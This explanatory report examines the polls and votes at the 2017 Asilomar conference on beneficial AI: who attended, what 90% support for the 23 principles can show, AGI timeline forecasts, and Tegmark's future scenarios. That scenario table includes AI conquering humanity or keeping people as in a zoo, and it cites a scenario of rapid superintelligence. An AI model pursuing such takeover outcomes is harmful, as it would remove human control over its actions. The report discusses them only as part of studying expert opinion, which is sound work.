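# Polls of attendees at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI

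## The conference, its attendees and the questions they were asked

About 160 AI researchers, company executives and scholars from other fields attended the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI at a conference centre in California from 5 to 8 January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised it. The Institute polled the participants on a draft list of principles for AI and published, as the Asilomar AI Principles, the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Biologists had met at the same venue in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA.

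Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Institute, described the meeting later that year in *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI. The book also discusses when experts expect machines to match or overtake human intelligence, and what sort of future people want if that happens. A vote on principles measures neither, but readers can easily confuse these subjects because the book covers them all.

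### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Tegmark started the Institute in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Their first big goal, he explains in chapter 1, was to make AI-safety research mainstream. AI researchers at the time often dismissed talk of AI risk as scaremongering, and some who did worry kept quiet for fear of looking like technophobes. (The Institute has since taken a harder line. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it publicised a call to prohibit superintelligence and released a US opinion poll of its own.)

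The organisers designed their first conference around that reluctance. For the meeting, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015, they chose the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", and kept journalists out. They also did not make it public until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the goal as finding promising research directions. The meeting led to a research agenda and an open letter that over 8,000 people signed, as *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) recounts. It also led Elon Musk to give $10 million for safety research, and reviewers chose 37 of about 300 applicant teams to fund.

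Two years later, the organisers held the Asilomar meeting to discern the AI community's "shared vision for AI, should it exist", according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Staff condensed existing reports on AI into a draft list of principles, sent it to the participants for comment and revised it. At the conference, they put the revised list to small groups and then to a final survey.

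The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, saw a second purpose. *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Alexander, 2017) calls the event partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". By his account, the organisers placed an afternoon on superintelligence between safer topics, such as automation and autonomous weapons, so that prestigious researchers could hear other prestigious people call for an end to the taboo. He thought this made everyone aware that everyone agreed on the value of alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". This is one guest's half-joking impression, but it is relevant to the vote because participants filled in the final survey at a meeting also meant to change what researchers felt able to say in public.

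### Who came

The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only" in its *Asilomar AI Principles*. Alexander tried to get out of his invitation by saying he knew nothing about programming, but the organisers told him they wanted people from diverse fields.

Accounts of the attendance vary. Some give "more than 100", while *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (2017), from IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, gives 150. The best evidence is two lists of names. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists 141 people in the group photograph, one of them only as a question mark, and 16 more who missed it, for a total of 157. Tegmark prints the same photograph in the epilogue of *Life 3.0* with the same 141 and adds six late arrivals. Two of the six, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, are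 not on Conn's list, although both were on the programme. Together the lists give 159 people.

The number of attendees is known only approximately, at about 160. The total includes nine of the Institute's local organisers, and a few of the people missing from the photograph may have come only for a two-day workshop for the Institute's grant recipients. The workshop ran just before the conference, which is why some accounts describe a five-day event. A figure of over 1,000 appears in the academic literature, but it is an error and may come from confusing the attendees with the people who later signed the principles.

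The range of fields was unusual for an AI conference. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, remembers three main groups: people from the tech industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. The academics disliked speculation, he writes, because earlier overpromising had given their field a bad reputation. He had barely sat down when a stranger asked him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. His account, written nearly ten years later, leaves out a good part of the programme, which also included economists (Erik Brynjolfsson, Jeffrey Sachs), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch. Tegmark's epilogue mentions industry attendees from DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Baidu. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, which was then about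 a year old.

The attendees included sceptics. In chapter 1 Tegmark uses "techno-skeptics" for people who think superhuman AI is so hard to build that it will not arrive for hundreds of years, and that it is silly to worry about it now. His main example is Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, who had compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng spoke at Asilomar on a panel about automation and work. Larry Page and Ray Kurzweil also attended. Tegmark places them in the opposite camp of "digital utopians", who expect superhuman AI and welcome it. Well-known figures in AI safety, among them Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, made up a third camp. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had told Tegmark he was 100% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, is on neither list.

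So the spread of opinion was wide, but that leaves open how many people stood at each point of it. The names allow some rough counting:

- At the workshop, 25 people gave talks as winners of the Institute's safety grants. All 25 are on the attendance list, where they make up about one in six.
- Of the 79 people in the caption to the 2015 group photograph, 47 came back in 2017.
- Three of the conference's financial sponsors (Musk, Tallinn and the investor Alexander Tamas) were also participants.

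The conference invited researchers who had won safety grants, so attendees were much more likely than a random AI researcher to think safety mattered before they were polled. This does not mean the gathering was rigged, since grant winners were an obvious group to invite to a conference on safety. Attendees were also mostly American and European, and Alexander reports that they realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

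### What the confidentiality policy hides

In Puerto Rico the organisers had imposed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who said what. Asilomar had a gentler version that the organisers called a "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Under it, Conn posted slides and videos only with the speaker's approval. Alexander describes a policy that discouraged blow-by-blow accounts, so that people would not worry about how others might report their words.

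Most speakers seem to have agreed to publication, so anyone can still watch much of what happened on stage. The small-group sessions, where participants argued over the wording of the principles, have no transcript, and outsiders know of them only from scattered recollections. Alexander found most of the drafts to be "generic platitudes" and enjoyed a calm discussion at his own table, which a Harvard philosophy professor moderated. His girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". These accounts don't show how common either experience was. The public record also doesn't link votes to people, so outsiders can't check whether, for example, executives and academics voted differently.

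### Support, forecast and preference

Two terms recur in what people said and wrote about the long-term future at Asilomar. Tegmark defines both in a glossary in chapter 1. Human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can accomplish "any cognitive task at least as well as humans". Superintelligence is "general intelligence far beyond human level".

The definition of AGI sets a high but fairly definite bar, since AI fails it if people still do better at a single cognitive task. "Far beyond", in the definition of superintelligence, is less definite, so two people could expect exactly the same course of events and still date its arrival differently. People also disagree about how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. Tegmark uses "intelligence explosion" only for the case in which self-improving AI gets there rapidly. A poll about the date of AGI is therefore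 poor evidence about the date of superintelligence, and vice versa.

A poll on these subjects can measure at least three different things.

Attendees voted on whether to support each principle as worded. One they approved, Capability Caution, is that people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree about those limits. Agreement with a principle can reveal little else about a person's views. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with Capability Caution because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any sort. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he thought this a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss.

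In a **forecast**, respondents typically give the year by which they think there is at least a 50% chance of human-level AGI. The usual summary is the median, the middle answer when the dates are put in order. Unlike a vote on a principle, a forecast will eventually prove right or wrong.

In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asks about preference: "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI?" What people want can differ from what they expect, since someone could dread superintelligent AI and still expect it within a decade. Tegmark argues that people should ask what they want to happen and then try to create it, instead of passively asking what will happen.

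In the conference programme, the topic of the superintelligence panel was both what would likely happen if researchers built human-level AGI and what the panellists would like to happen. The same online survey asks "Will it be a good thing?", which calls for a forecast and a value judgement at once, and readers cannot tell from an answer how much of each went into it.

### The records

Five kinds of record bear on what people at Asilomar, or people interested in it, thought.

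| Record | Who answered | What it measures | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendee vote, January 2017 | Conference participants | Support for each version of each draft principle | The 23 principles that passed and a few percentages; the Institute's announcement has no tally by principle |
| Forecast or preference poll of attendees | AI researchers at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference | Forecast of human-level AGI | The median and a remark on the spread, in chapter 1 of *Life 3.0* |
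| Superintelligence panel, 7 January 2017 | Nine invited speakers | Forecasts and preferences, in conversation | Video of the discussion |
| Signatures on the principles | Anyone who chose to sign | Support for the list as a whole | Names and totals |
| Online survey for *Life 3.0* | Anyone who chose to take it | Forecasts and preferences | Running summaries of the answers |

The second row could mislead, because the Institute's account of the Asilomar meeting describes only surveys about the principles. The forecast poll in chapter 1 comes from the earlier conference, which was smaller and shared only some of its attendees with Asilomar. That poll covered the AI researchers there, not the economists or lawyers.

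The panel is the fullest record of what individual participants thought about superintelligence, and the least like a poll. Tegmark moderated it, and the panellists answered one after another in front of an audience. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists the panellists as Musk, Russell, Kurzweil, Hassabis, Bostrom, Tallinn, the writer Sam Harris, the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Bart Selman. Ng was not on the panel.

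The principles gathered signatures quickly once they were online. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, counted over 1,500 by 31 January. The list eventually reached 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. *Activism by the AI Community* refers to "several thousand AI researchers", which is closer to the total number of signatories than to the number of researchers. People could sign without having been at Asilomar, but they had to endorse the whole list. Some signed with reservations. The philosopher Patrick Lin, a participant, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he supported the list because it consolidated earlier proposals, but he questioned the meaning of "beneficial" in the first principle and "commensurate" in the twenty-first.

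The online survey is by far the largest of the five, with 14,866 respondents in the summary that Tegmark posted. They were people who had come across the book or the Institute's website and chose to answer, and the summary doesn't separate AI researchers from other respondents.

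## The vote on the principles and what 90% support means

### From earlier reports to the final survey

The Future of Life Institute's staff drafted the principles from other people's reports. Stanford University, the US government and the engineers' association IEEE had published long lists of recommendations on AI, and several large companies had written tenets for a joint body, the Partnership on AI. Tegmark recounts in *Life 3.0* that his colleague Lucas Perry read all of these and dozens of other documents, and extracted the opinions in them. The team then merged similar opinions, cut the bureaucratic language and added some unpublished views from talks. The Institute says it looked for "areas of overlap", so the draft favoured ideas that several groups already shared.

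In December 2016, a month before the conference, the Institute sent the draft to participants and asked for improvements and additions. Tegmark concedes that this version still contained plenty of ambiguity and contradiction. Staff revised it heavily after the replies, and participants discussed the new version in small groups at Asilomar. Each group took the principles that interested its members most, so the people who edited a principle were not a representative sample of attendees. The groups proposed new principles, changes to old ones and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle.

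The organisers then surveyed all attendees on every version of every principle. They published 23 principles, each with at least 90% support. Some got over 97%, according to Tegmark.

Tegmark's account suggests that the organisers chose the 90% threshold after seeing the results, though the timing is not clear. He said the level of agreement in the final survey astonished the team and "allowed us to set a high bar". A threshold of 80% might have given them a longer list. The organisers still lost some popular principles that fell short at the last minute, including a few of Tegmark's own favourites.

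The Future of Life Institute's announcement does not give the tally for each principle, the answers people could choose from, the number who voted or the drafts that failed. The Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, an index of 14 articles and 15 interviews, does not give them either. Each omission limits what a reader can conclude from the 90% figure.

- The announcement describes the 90% as a share of the conference participants, of whom there were about 160. If only 100 of them filled in the survey, 90 supporters would be 56% of the people who came. Nothing suggests that turnout was that low, but outsiders can't rule it out.
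- Suppose that 80 of 100 voters said yes, 5 said no and 15 had no opinion. Support is then 80% of everyone or 94% of those who took a side, and the principle passes only on the second count.
- Without tallies, readers can't tell whether the principles on long-term AI scraped in at 90% or sailed through at 97%.
- The failed drafts would probably be the best guide to what the attendees disagreed about. A published list of everything that passed can't serve that purpose.

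### What the 23 principles cover

The Future of Life Institute divides the principles into three groups. The five under "Research Issues" call for research aimed at beneficial AI, funding for work on how to keep it beneficial, exchange between researchers and policymakers, a cooperative research culture, and not cutting corners on safety. The thirteen under "Ethics and Values", the largest group, include safety, explanations for failures, the alignment of AI with human values, privacy, shared prosperity, human control, and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

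The last five, under "Longer-term Issues", are the ones that bear on superintelligence, although only Common Good mentions it by name.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability Caution | No strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI | How likely superhuman AI is |
| Importance | Care and resources to match the profound change that advanced AI could bring | How likely the change is, and how much care would match it |
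| Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of each risk, especially catastrophic or existential ones | How large the expected impact is |
| Recursive Self-Improvement | Strict safety and control measures for AI designed to improve or copy itself in ways that could lead to rapid growth | Which measures, and whether anyone should build such systems |
| Common Good | Superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for the benefit of all humanity | Which ideals, who decides, and whether to build it at all |

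None of the five principles contains a date or settles whether people should build superintelligence. A voter who hoped to build it within five years could support Common Good, and so could one who wanted nobody ever to build it but saw the principle as a restraint on those who would try.

Tegmark argues that many of the principles nevertheless have "real teeth", as negating them shows. His first example is convincing, because anyone who insists that superintelligence is impossible is making a strong assumption about upper limits and so violates Capability Caution. Since the meeting included prominent sceptics, 90% support for that principle is a meaningful finding. His second example, that calling research on existential risk from AI a total waste violates Risks, is weaker. That principle asks only for effort in proportion to expected impact, so someone who puts the impact at zero can support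 it and still call the research a waste.

Patrick Lin described the opposite problem to Conn. If an AI risk would affect everyone on Earth but has a probability of 0.000001%, he said, the size of the harm can dominate the calculation and mislead people about how much effort the risk deserves. Supporters of the same principle could therefore conclude that society should do almost nothing or almost anything, depending on the numbers they start from.

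### The arithmetic of 90%

All 23 principles could pass with 90% support even if no attendee supported the whole list. Suppose that 100 people voted and each principle had exactly 90 supporters. Each principle would then have ten non-supporters, which makes 230 refusals across the list. That total could come from 70 people rejecting two principles each and the other 30 rejecting three each.

At the other extreme, the same ten people refuse every time and the other 90 support the whole list. If a person's answer on one principle were unrelated to their answers on the others, about 9% (0.9 to the 23rd power) would support all 23.

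| How the refusals fall among 100 voters | Support all 23, each at 90% | Support all 23, each at 97% | Support all five long-term principles, each at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread as widely as possible | 0 | 31 | 50 |
| Independent | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Always the same people | 90 | 97 | 90 |

The share of voters who backed all 23 principles is unknown. Some principles got more than 90% support, and opinions on related principles surely went together to some extent, both of which raise that share. But average support would have to exceed about 95.7% to guarantee that even one voter in 100 backed all of them.

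The guarantee is much stronger for the five long-term principles. With at least 90% support for each, there were at most 50 refusals for every 100 voters, so at least half of the voters must have supported all five. This is true regardless of how people's answers were related.

The 90% threshold is weaker evidence of what any particular group thought. If 20 of the 100 voters were sceptical AI researchers, half of them could reject a principle and it would still pass, provided everyone else supported it.

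After the survey, the organisers passed a sign-up sheet around the auditorium. Tegmark writes that the 90% rule had made most participants comfortable endorsing the full list, which counts against the extreme case where nobody supported all of it. But people can sign a list without supporting every item. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagreed with some of the wording but signed because he thought it important to send a message. *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017) reports that he found "assured" perhaps too strong in the value alignment principle, which says highly autonomous systems should be designed so that their goals "can be assured to align with human values". He would have preferred wording closer to a promise to do our best.

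### How rival wordings raise the score

A survey that offers several versions of a principle will tend to find more support than one that offers a single version, mainly because drafters can add qualifications until objectors agree. The Safety principle, for example, asks that AI systems be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". If 80 of 100 voters would support it without the last four words and 95 with them, the organisers would publish the second version. Readers would then conclude that over 90% want verifiable safety, although a fifth of the voters would not support asking for it without the qualification.

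Even the qualified version can mean different things. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene called the Safety principle "kind of a no-brainer". But he noted that "verifiably" could mean a mathematical proof, which might be impossible, or just that the builders had taken some steps to make a good outcome likely.

Chance adds to the effect, because people working through a long survey sometimes tick a box they would leave blank on another day. If each of 100 voters has an 88% chance of supporting a wording, that wording has about a one in three chance of reaching 90 votes. With three equally popular wordings and independent votes, the chance that at least one reaches 90 is about 70%. At Asilomar the same people voted on all the versions, so the gain from chance would have been smaller.

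Drafters are supposed to look for wording that people can accept, but this means that support for the published sentence may overstate support for the idea behind it, at least for the principles that had rival versions. The Institute doesn't identify those principles or explain how it chose when more than one version passed.

### Support for a sentence and agreement on its substance

Two computer scientists endorsed the Risks principle but held different views of the danger. Bart Selman of Cornell was quite certain that the danger was above zero. He told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that even a small probability of a very grave outcome deserves serious attention, though only from part of the research community. Dan Weld's reaction to the same principle was "How could I disagree?", since nobody should ignore the risks of any technology. But he was uneasy about what he took to be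 its premise, that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk, and he didn't think people should spend much time worrying about that. If they voted as they later spoke, both men are in the 90%, though a question about how urgent the problem was would have separated them.

Weld had the same trouble with Capability Caution. He accepted the sentence but objected to the alarm he heard in it. Selman took the principle to rule out strong assumptions in both directions, including the assumption that superhuman AI will arrive, although its wording covers only upper limits. Gizmodo, reporting on the principles in 2017, presented it as a warning never to underestimate artificial superintelligence. These three readings are quite different, and a vote on the principle doesn't show which one a voter had in mind.

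In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld says many of the principles would hold just as well with "biotech" or "pesticides" in place of "artificial intelligence". Support for such a principle is weak evidence of what the voter thinks of AI in particular. The arms-race principle also bothered him. An arms race needs two sides, and each can insist that it is only improving its own weapons while the other races, so he could not see what force the principle had. He was "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because some principles seemed to him much more important than others and the list didn't reflect that, but he signed because he agreed with its spirit.

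Scott Alexander was blunter and thought most of the drafts were platitudes, yet some tables argued fiercely about them. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* he jokes that brilliant people debating platitudes are like people in a sensory deprivation tank, who hallucinate because they have nothing to perceive. A more charitable explanation is that they were arguing about what the sentences implied, as Weld did, or about drafts that later failed. Selman remembered that most principles drew an "of course" over lunch and that people modified some of the others. The recollections are compatible if a minority of drafts caused most of the arguments, but without a record of the sessions this is a guess.

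Lin defends the list as a consolidation of earlier proposals, "something like a meta-analysis", which partly answers the criticism that it is bland. If that was the aim, familiar content is a merit. It also makes the high support less surprising, because the staff had picked ideas that recurred across expert reports and then asked experts to vote on them. But the comparison slightly overstates the rigour of the process. In a statistical meta-analysis, researchers combine results by stated rules that others can check, whereas the Institute's announcement doesn't trace any principle to the reports behind it.

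Greene thought publishing the principles was valuable because of the timing. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would control the most powerful AI, so most people could comfortably say that it should serve everyone. He wanted that expectation on record before anyone had a strong selfish interest in violating it. This is a good argument for publishing even obvious principles, but it weakens the vote as evidence of firm commitment, because Greene himself expected that people might feel differently once they had that power.

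Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Anthony Aguirre, one of the Institute's founders, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, so long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the first principle contrasts "undirected" intelligence with "beneficial" intelligence, although an undirected system could do good and a controlled one could do harm. They also note that the principle on personal privacy covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them. A voter could therefore have supported it while holding any view on how free companies should be to collect such data.

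### Votes and signatures

The 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers, are separate from the vote. Even if all of the roughly 160 attendees signed, they would make up less than 3% of the total. The number of signatures kept growing long after the conference. Gizmodo reported an early count of nearly 2,300, including 880 researchers, and the Institute's page still lists an intermediate count of 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others beside the larger total. Across those three counts, the researchers' share fell from about 38% to 31%.

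The signatures can't be converted into a percentage like the one from the vote, because nobody recorded how many people read the list and declined to sign. Signing also meant endorsing all 23 principles, so someone who couldn't accept one of them had to either sign anyway or leave their name off, just like people who had never heard of the list.

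## When superintelligence would come, and whether people wanted it

### The dates from Puerto Rico and Asilomar

Tegmark (2017) gives a forecast from each of the Institute's two conferences in *Life 3.0*. In the Puerto Rico poll, reported in chapter 1, the median date for an even chance of human-level AGI was 2055, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. In one sentence near the end of chapter 4, Tegmark writes that the date "had dropped to 2047" at a follow-up conference two years later. He doesn't name the conference, but only Asilomar fits the description.

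Neither the Institute's announcement of the principles nor the conference programme mentions a forecast poll. Tegmark doesn't give the number of respondents, the exact question or the spread of the answers. He compares the date with the guesses of the AI experts at Puerto Rico, so presumably only the AI experts answered at Asilomar too. According to the programme that Conn posted, speakers did discuss on the Saturday morning whether human-level AI would happen, "and if so, when and how".

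Sources disagree on the median forecast from Puerto Rico. Tegmark gives 2055 twice in the book, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web version of the passage in chapter 1, gives 2045. The institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also gives 2045, but it says higher up on the same page that most of the Puerto Rico researchers guessed a date before 2060. Both statements could be true, though someone summarising a median of 2045 would more naturally have written "before 2050". The word "dropped" also makes sense only if the earlier forecast was later than 2047. So 2055 is probably right and 2045 a slip, but outsiders would need the raw answers to be sure.

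How much opinion changed between the conferences depends on whether the earlier median was 2045 or 2055. If it was 2055, the expected wait fell from 40 years to 30 when the median moved to 2047. If it was 2045, the wait was 30 years both times and opinion had hardly moved.

Many of the people at Asilomar had not been in Puerto Rico, so even a real fall doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. People did have reasons to reconsider, though. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the new interest in superintelligence to AI passing milestones that experts had thought were decades away.

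### What a median leaves out

A median does not show how widely answers vary. If five researchers answer 2030, 2040, 2047, 2150 and 2500, the median is 2047, and it is still 2047 if the last two say "never" or the first two say "next year". Tegmark's remark about guesses of hundreds of years gives some idea of the spread at Puerto Rico, but he offers nothing similar for Asilomar.

A single year also doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks AGI is to arrive earlier or later. Two researchers who both name 2047 might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 2% and 25%, a difference that matters to anyone deciding how urgently to prepare. Some later surveys therefore ask for more than one probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the autumn of 2023, their combined forecast gave a 10%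 chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance that they would by 2047.

Tegmark concludes from polls of this kind that the leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know". That is fair for the exact date, but if half the researchers at Puerto Rico thought AGI more likely than not within 40 years, it is hard to be confident that it is centuries away. Tegmark relies on this when he argues that safety problems may take decades to solve, so researchers should start on them now unless they are certain that superhuman AI won't arrive this century. This argument requires only a non-negligible chance that it will, so it works equally well with a forecast of 2045, 2047 or 2055.

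### From human-level AGI to superintelligence

Tegmark introduces the Puerto Rico poll by asking how long it will take until machines greatly surpass human level, but the poll was about human-level AGI, which is a lower bar. He gives no date for superintelligence from either conference.

In chapter 4, he explains why the second date could follow the first by days or by decades. He uses Nick Bostrom's terms "optimization power", the amount of quality effort that goes into improving AI, and "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making progress. Once AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the optimization power available for the next. If recalcitrance stays about constant, the AI's capability doubles at regular intervals. These might be hours or days if better software is enough, but months or years if each step needs new hardware.

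Cost could also delay superintelligence. Tegmark imagines a first human-level AGI that costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. Its owners would keep paying human programmers to improve it, because they would be far cheaper. Handing that work to the AGI would make sense only once its cost fell well below a programmer's wage, which could take years of ordinary engineering.

A median estimate of 2047 for human-level AGI is therefore compatible with superintelligence arriving in 2047, in 2080 or never. People at Asilomar had not settled whether or how quickly one would follow the other. At the workshop just before the conference, one panel debated whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

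### How wording moves the date

The best comparison from the time is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. They gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable within 122 years, or by around 2138. Their forecasts were much earlier for machines that could do all tasks more cost-effectively than people.

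The same gap appeared in the 2023 survey. Grace gives 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task better than people should be able to take over every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Perhaps people who read "task" think about the progress of AI, while people who read "occupation" picture a surgeon or teacher and everything that person's job involves. The change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years, compared with 13 years for the task forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, an eventful period for AI.

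Small changes in the threshold also affect forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected that AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people do for pay within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% therefore doubled the median forecast. Tegmark's definition of AGI allows no exceptions, so the date when AI meets it depends heavily on the hardest tasks.

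If the Asilomar organisers had asked about occupations, the same attendees might well have given a date in the next century.

### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers that a standing panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this to happen if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster answered 80% and 2047.

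AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is more lenient than Tegmark's on the hardest tasks but stricter on the quality of work, and it adds a cost limit.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it isn't directly comparable with the one from Asilomar. An 80% chance that AGI comes at all, times a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so, is only 40%. To get to 50% overall, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the unconditional date at around 2057. (This is rough, because it treats the medians of separate questions as one person's answers.)

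The year 2047 has now come up in three polls, which makes opinion look steadier than it was.

| Poll | Who answered | What they expected in 2047 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, January 2017 | Presumably the AI experts present | Human-level AGI | 30 |
| Grace, autumn 2023 | Published AI researchers | Machines better than people at every task | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 21 |

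There is some evidence that the 2026 panel underestimated how fast AI would progress. Its median forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI could complete with 80% success software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR put the task length for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Superforecasters had predicted 3.5 hours and the public 3, so the model had passed the public's forecast and come close to the other two with more than seven months of the year left. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though forecasters can be wrong about the next few months without being equally wrong about the next 25 years.

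The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already described much faster progress in its scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. A scenario is not a median forecast, but if this one came true, the Asilomar date would be about two decades too late.

### Possible, likely and desirable

All nine speakers on the panel "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" said yes when the moderator asked whether superintelligence was possible, according to The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017). They gave no median estimate of when it would arrive. The article infers that the only remaining debate is about when computers will become more intelligent than people, but this doesn't follow, since superintelligence could be possible and still never happen.

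According to the Marketing AI Institute, a trade outlet, the panellists were asked separately about superintelligence, "Will it actually happen?", and could answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". Nearly all of them said yes at once. Bostrom said "probably", and Musk was clearly joking. Sam Harris added that only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event would prevent it. Tegmark's summary in the epilogue is slightly weaker, saying that all nine panellists agreed that superintelligence would probably be developed and that safety research was important.

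The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* reports that all the panellists agreed superintelligence may be only years or a decade away, but none of the remarks it quotes includes a date.

Those remarks are more useful as evidence of what the panellists wanted. Bostrom thought slow progress would be great, but found it hard to see how it could happen given the advantages of getting there first. Demis Hassabis liked the idea of leading developers agreeing to spend, say, three years verifying their systems. Musk saw only two possibilities, superintelligence or the destruction of civilisation, and so asked what kind of world people would want with superintelligence in it. These preferences concern how superintelligence should arrive, and a person could hold any of them while wishing that nobody would build it. Tegmark's summary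 doesn't cover whether the nine wanted it at all.

### Twelve scenarios and a survey for readers

Tegmark opens chapter 5 of *Life 3.0* by asking readers whether they want superintelligence. He then asks whether humans should survive, be replaced or merge with machines, and whether humans or machines should be in control. He also asks about conscious AI, suffering and the spread of life into space. To help readers decide, he describes twelve ways the next few thousand years could go.

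| Scenario | What happens | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist under property rights | No single power, but the superintelligences are strongest |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules that most people welcome | AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | People abolish property, guarantee incomes and have little incentive to build superintelligence | People, cyborgs and uploaded minds |
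| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | People, within the AI's limits |
| Protector god | An AI looks after human happiness but stays hidden | AI, though people feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use what it produces | Whoever holds the AI |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | AI |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who see them as worthy heirs | AI |
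| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people alive, unhappily | AI |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans the research | A human-led state |
| Reversion | Society goes back to pre-industrial technology | People |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out before building superintelligence | Nobody |

Tegmark tried the scenarios on friends and colleagues and found "no consensus whatsoever". People who liked one usually disliked something about it.

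One drawback of using the scenarios as survey options is that each combines several choices. Someone who picks the egalitarian utopia may want to abolish property, avoid superintelligence, or both. The futures without superintelligence are also mostly grim. One is a police state, another ends in extinction, and in Tegmark's version of reversion an engineered pandemic first cuts the population to about 100 million. He thought only a global totalitarian state could enforce a broad renunciation of technology, which explains the selection. But a reader who simply wanted countries to agree not to build superintelligence had no matching option.

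Many of the same questions appeared in the online survey for the book, which had 14,866 self-selected respondents. Some of them may have been at Asilomar, but this was not a poll of attendees. The text of Tegmark's summary includes no percentages, and he planned to keep updating the results, so any figure from the survey needs a date. He had advised readers to write down their answers before reading about the scenarios and to revisit them afterwards, but the summary doesn't separate first answers from later ones.

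### What researchers and the US public wanted later

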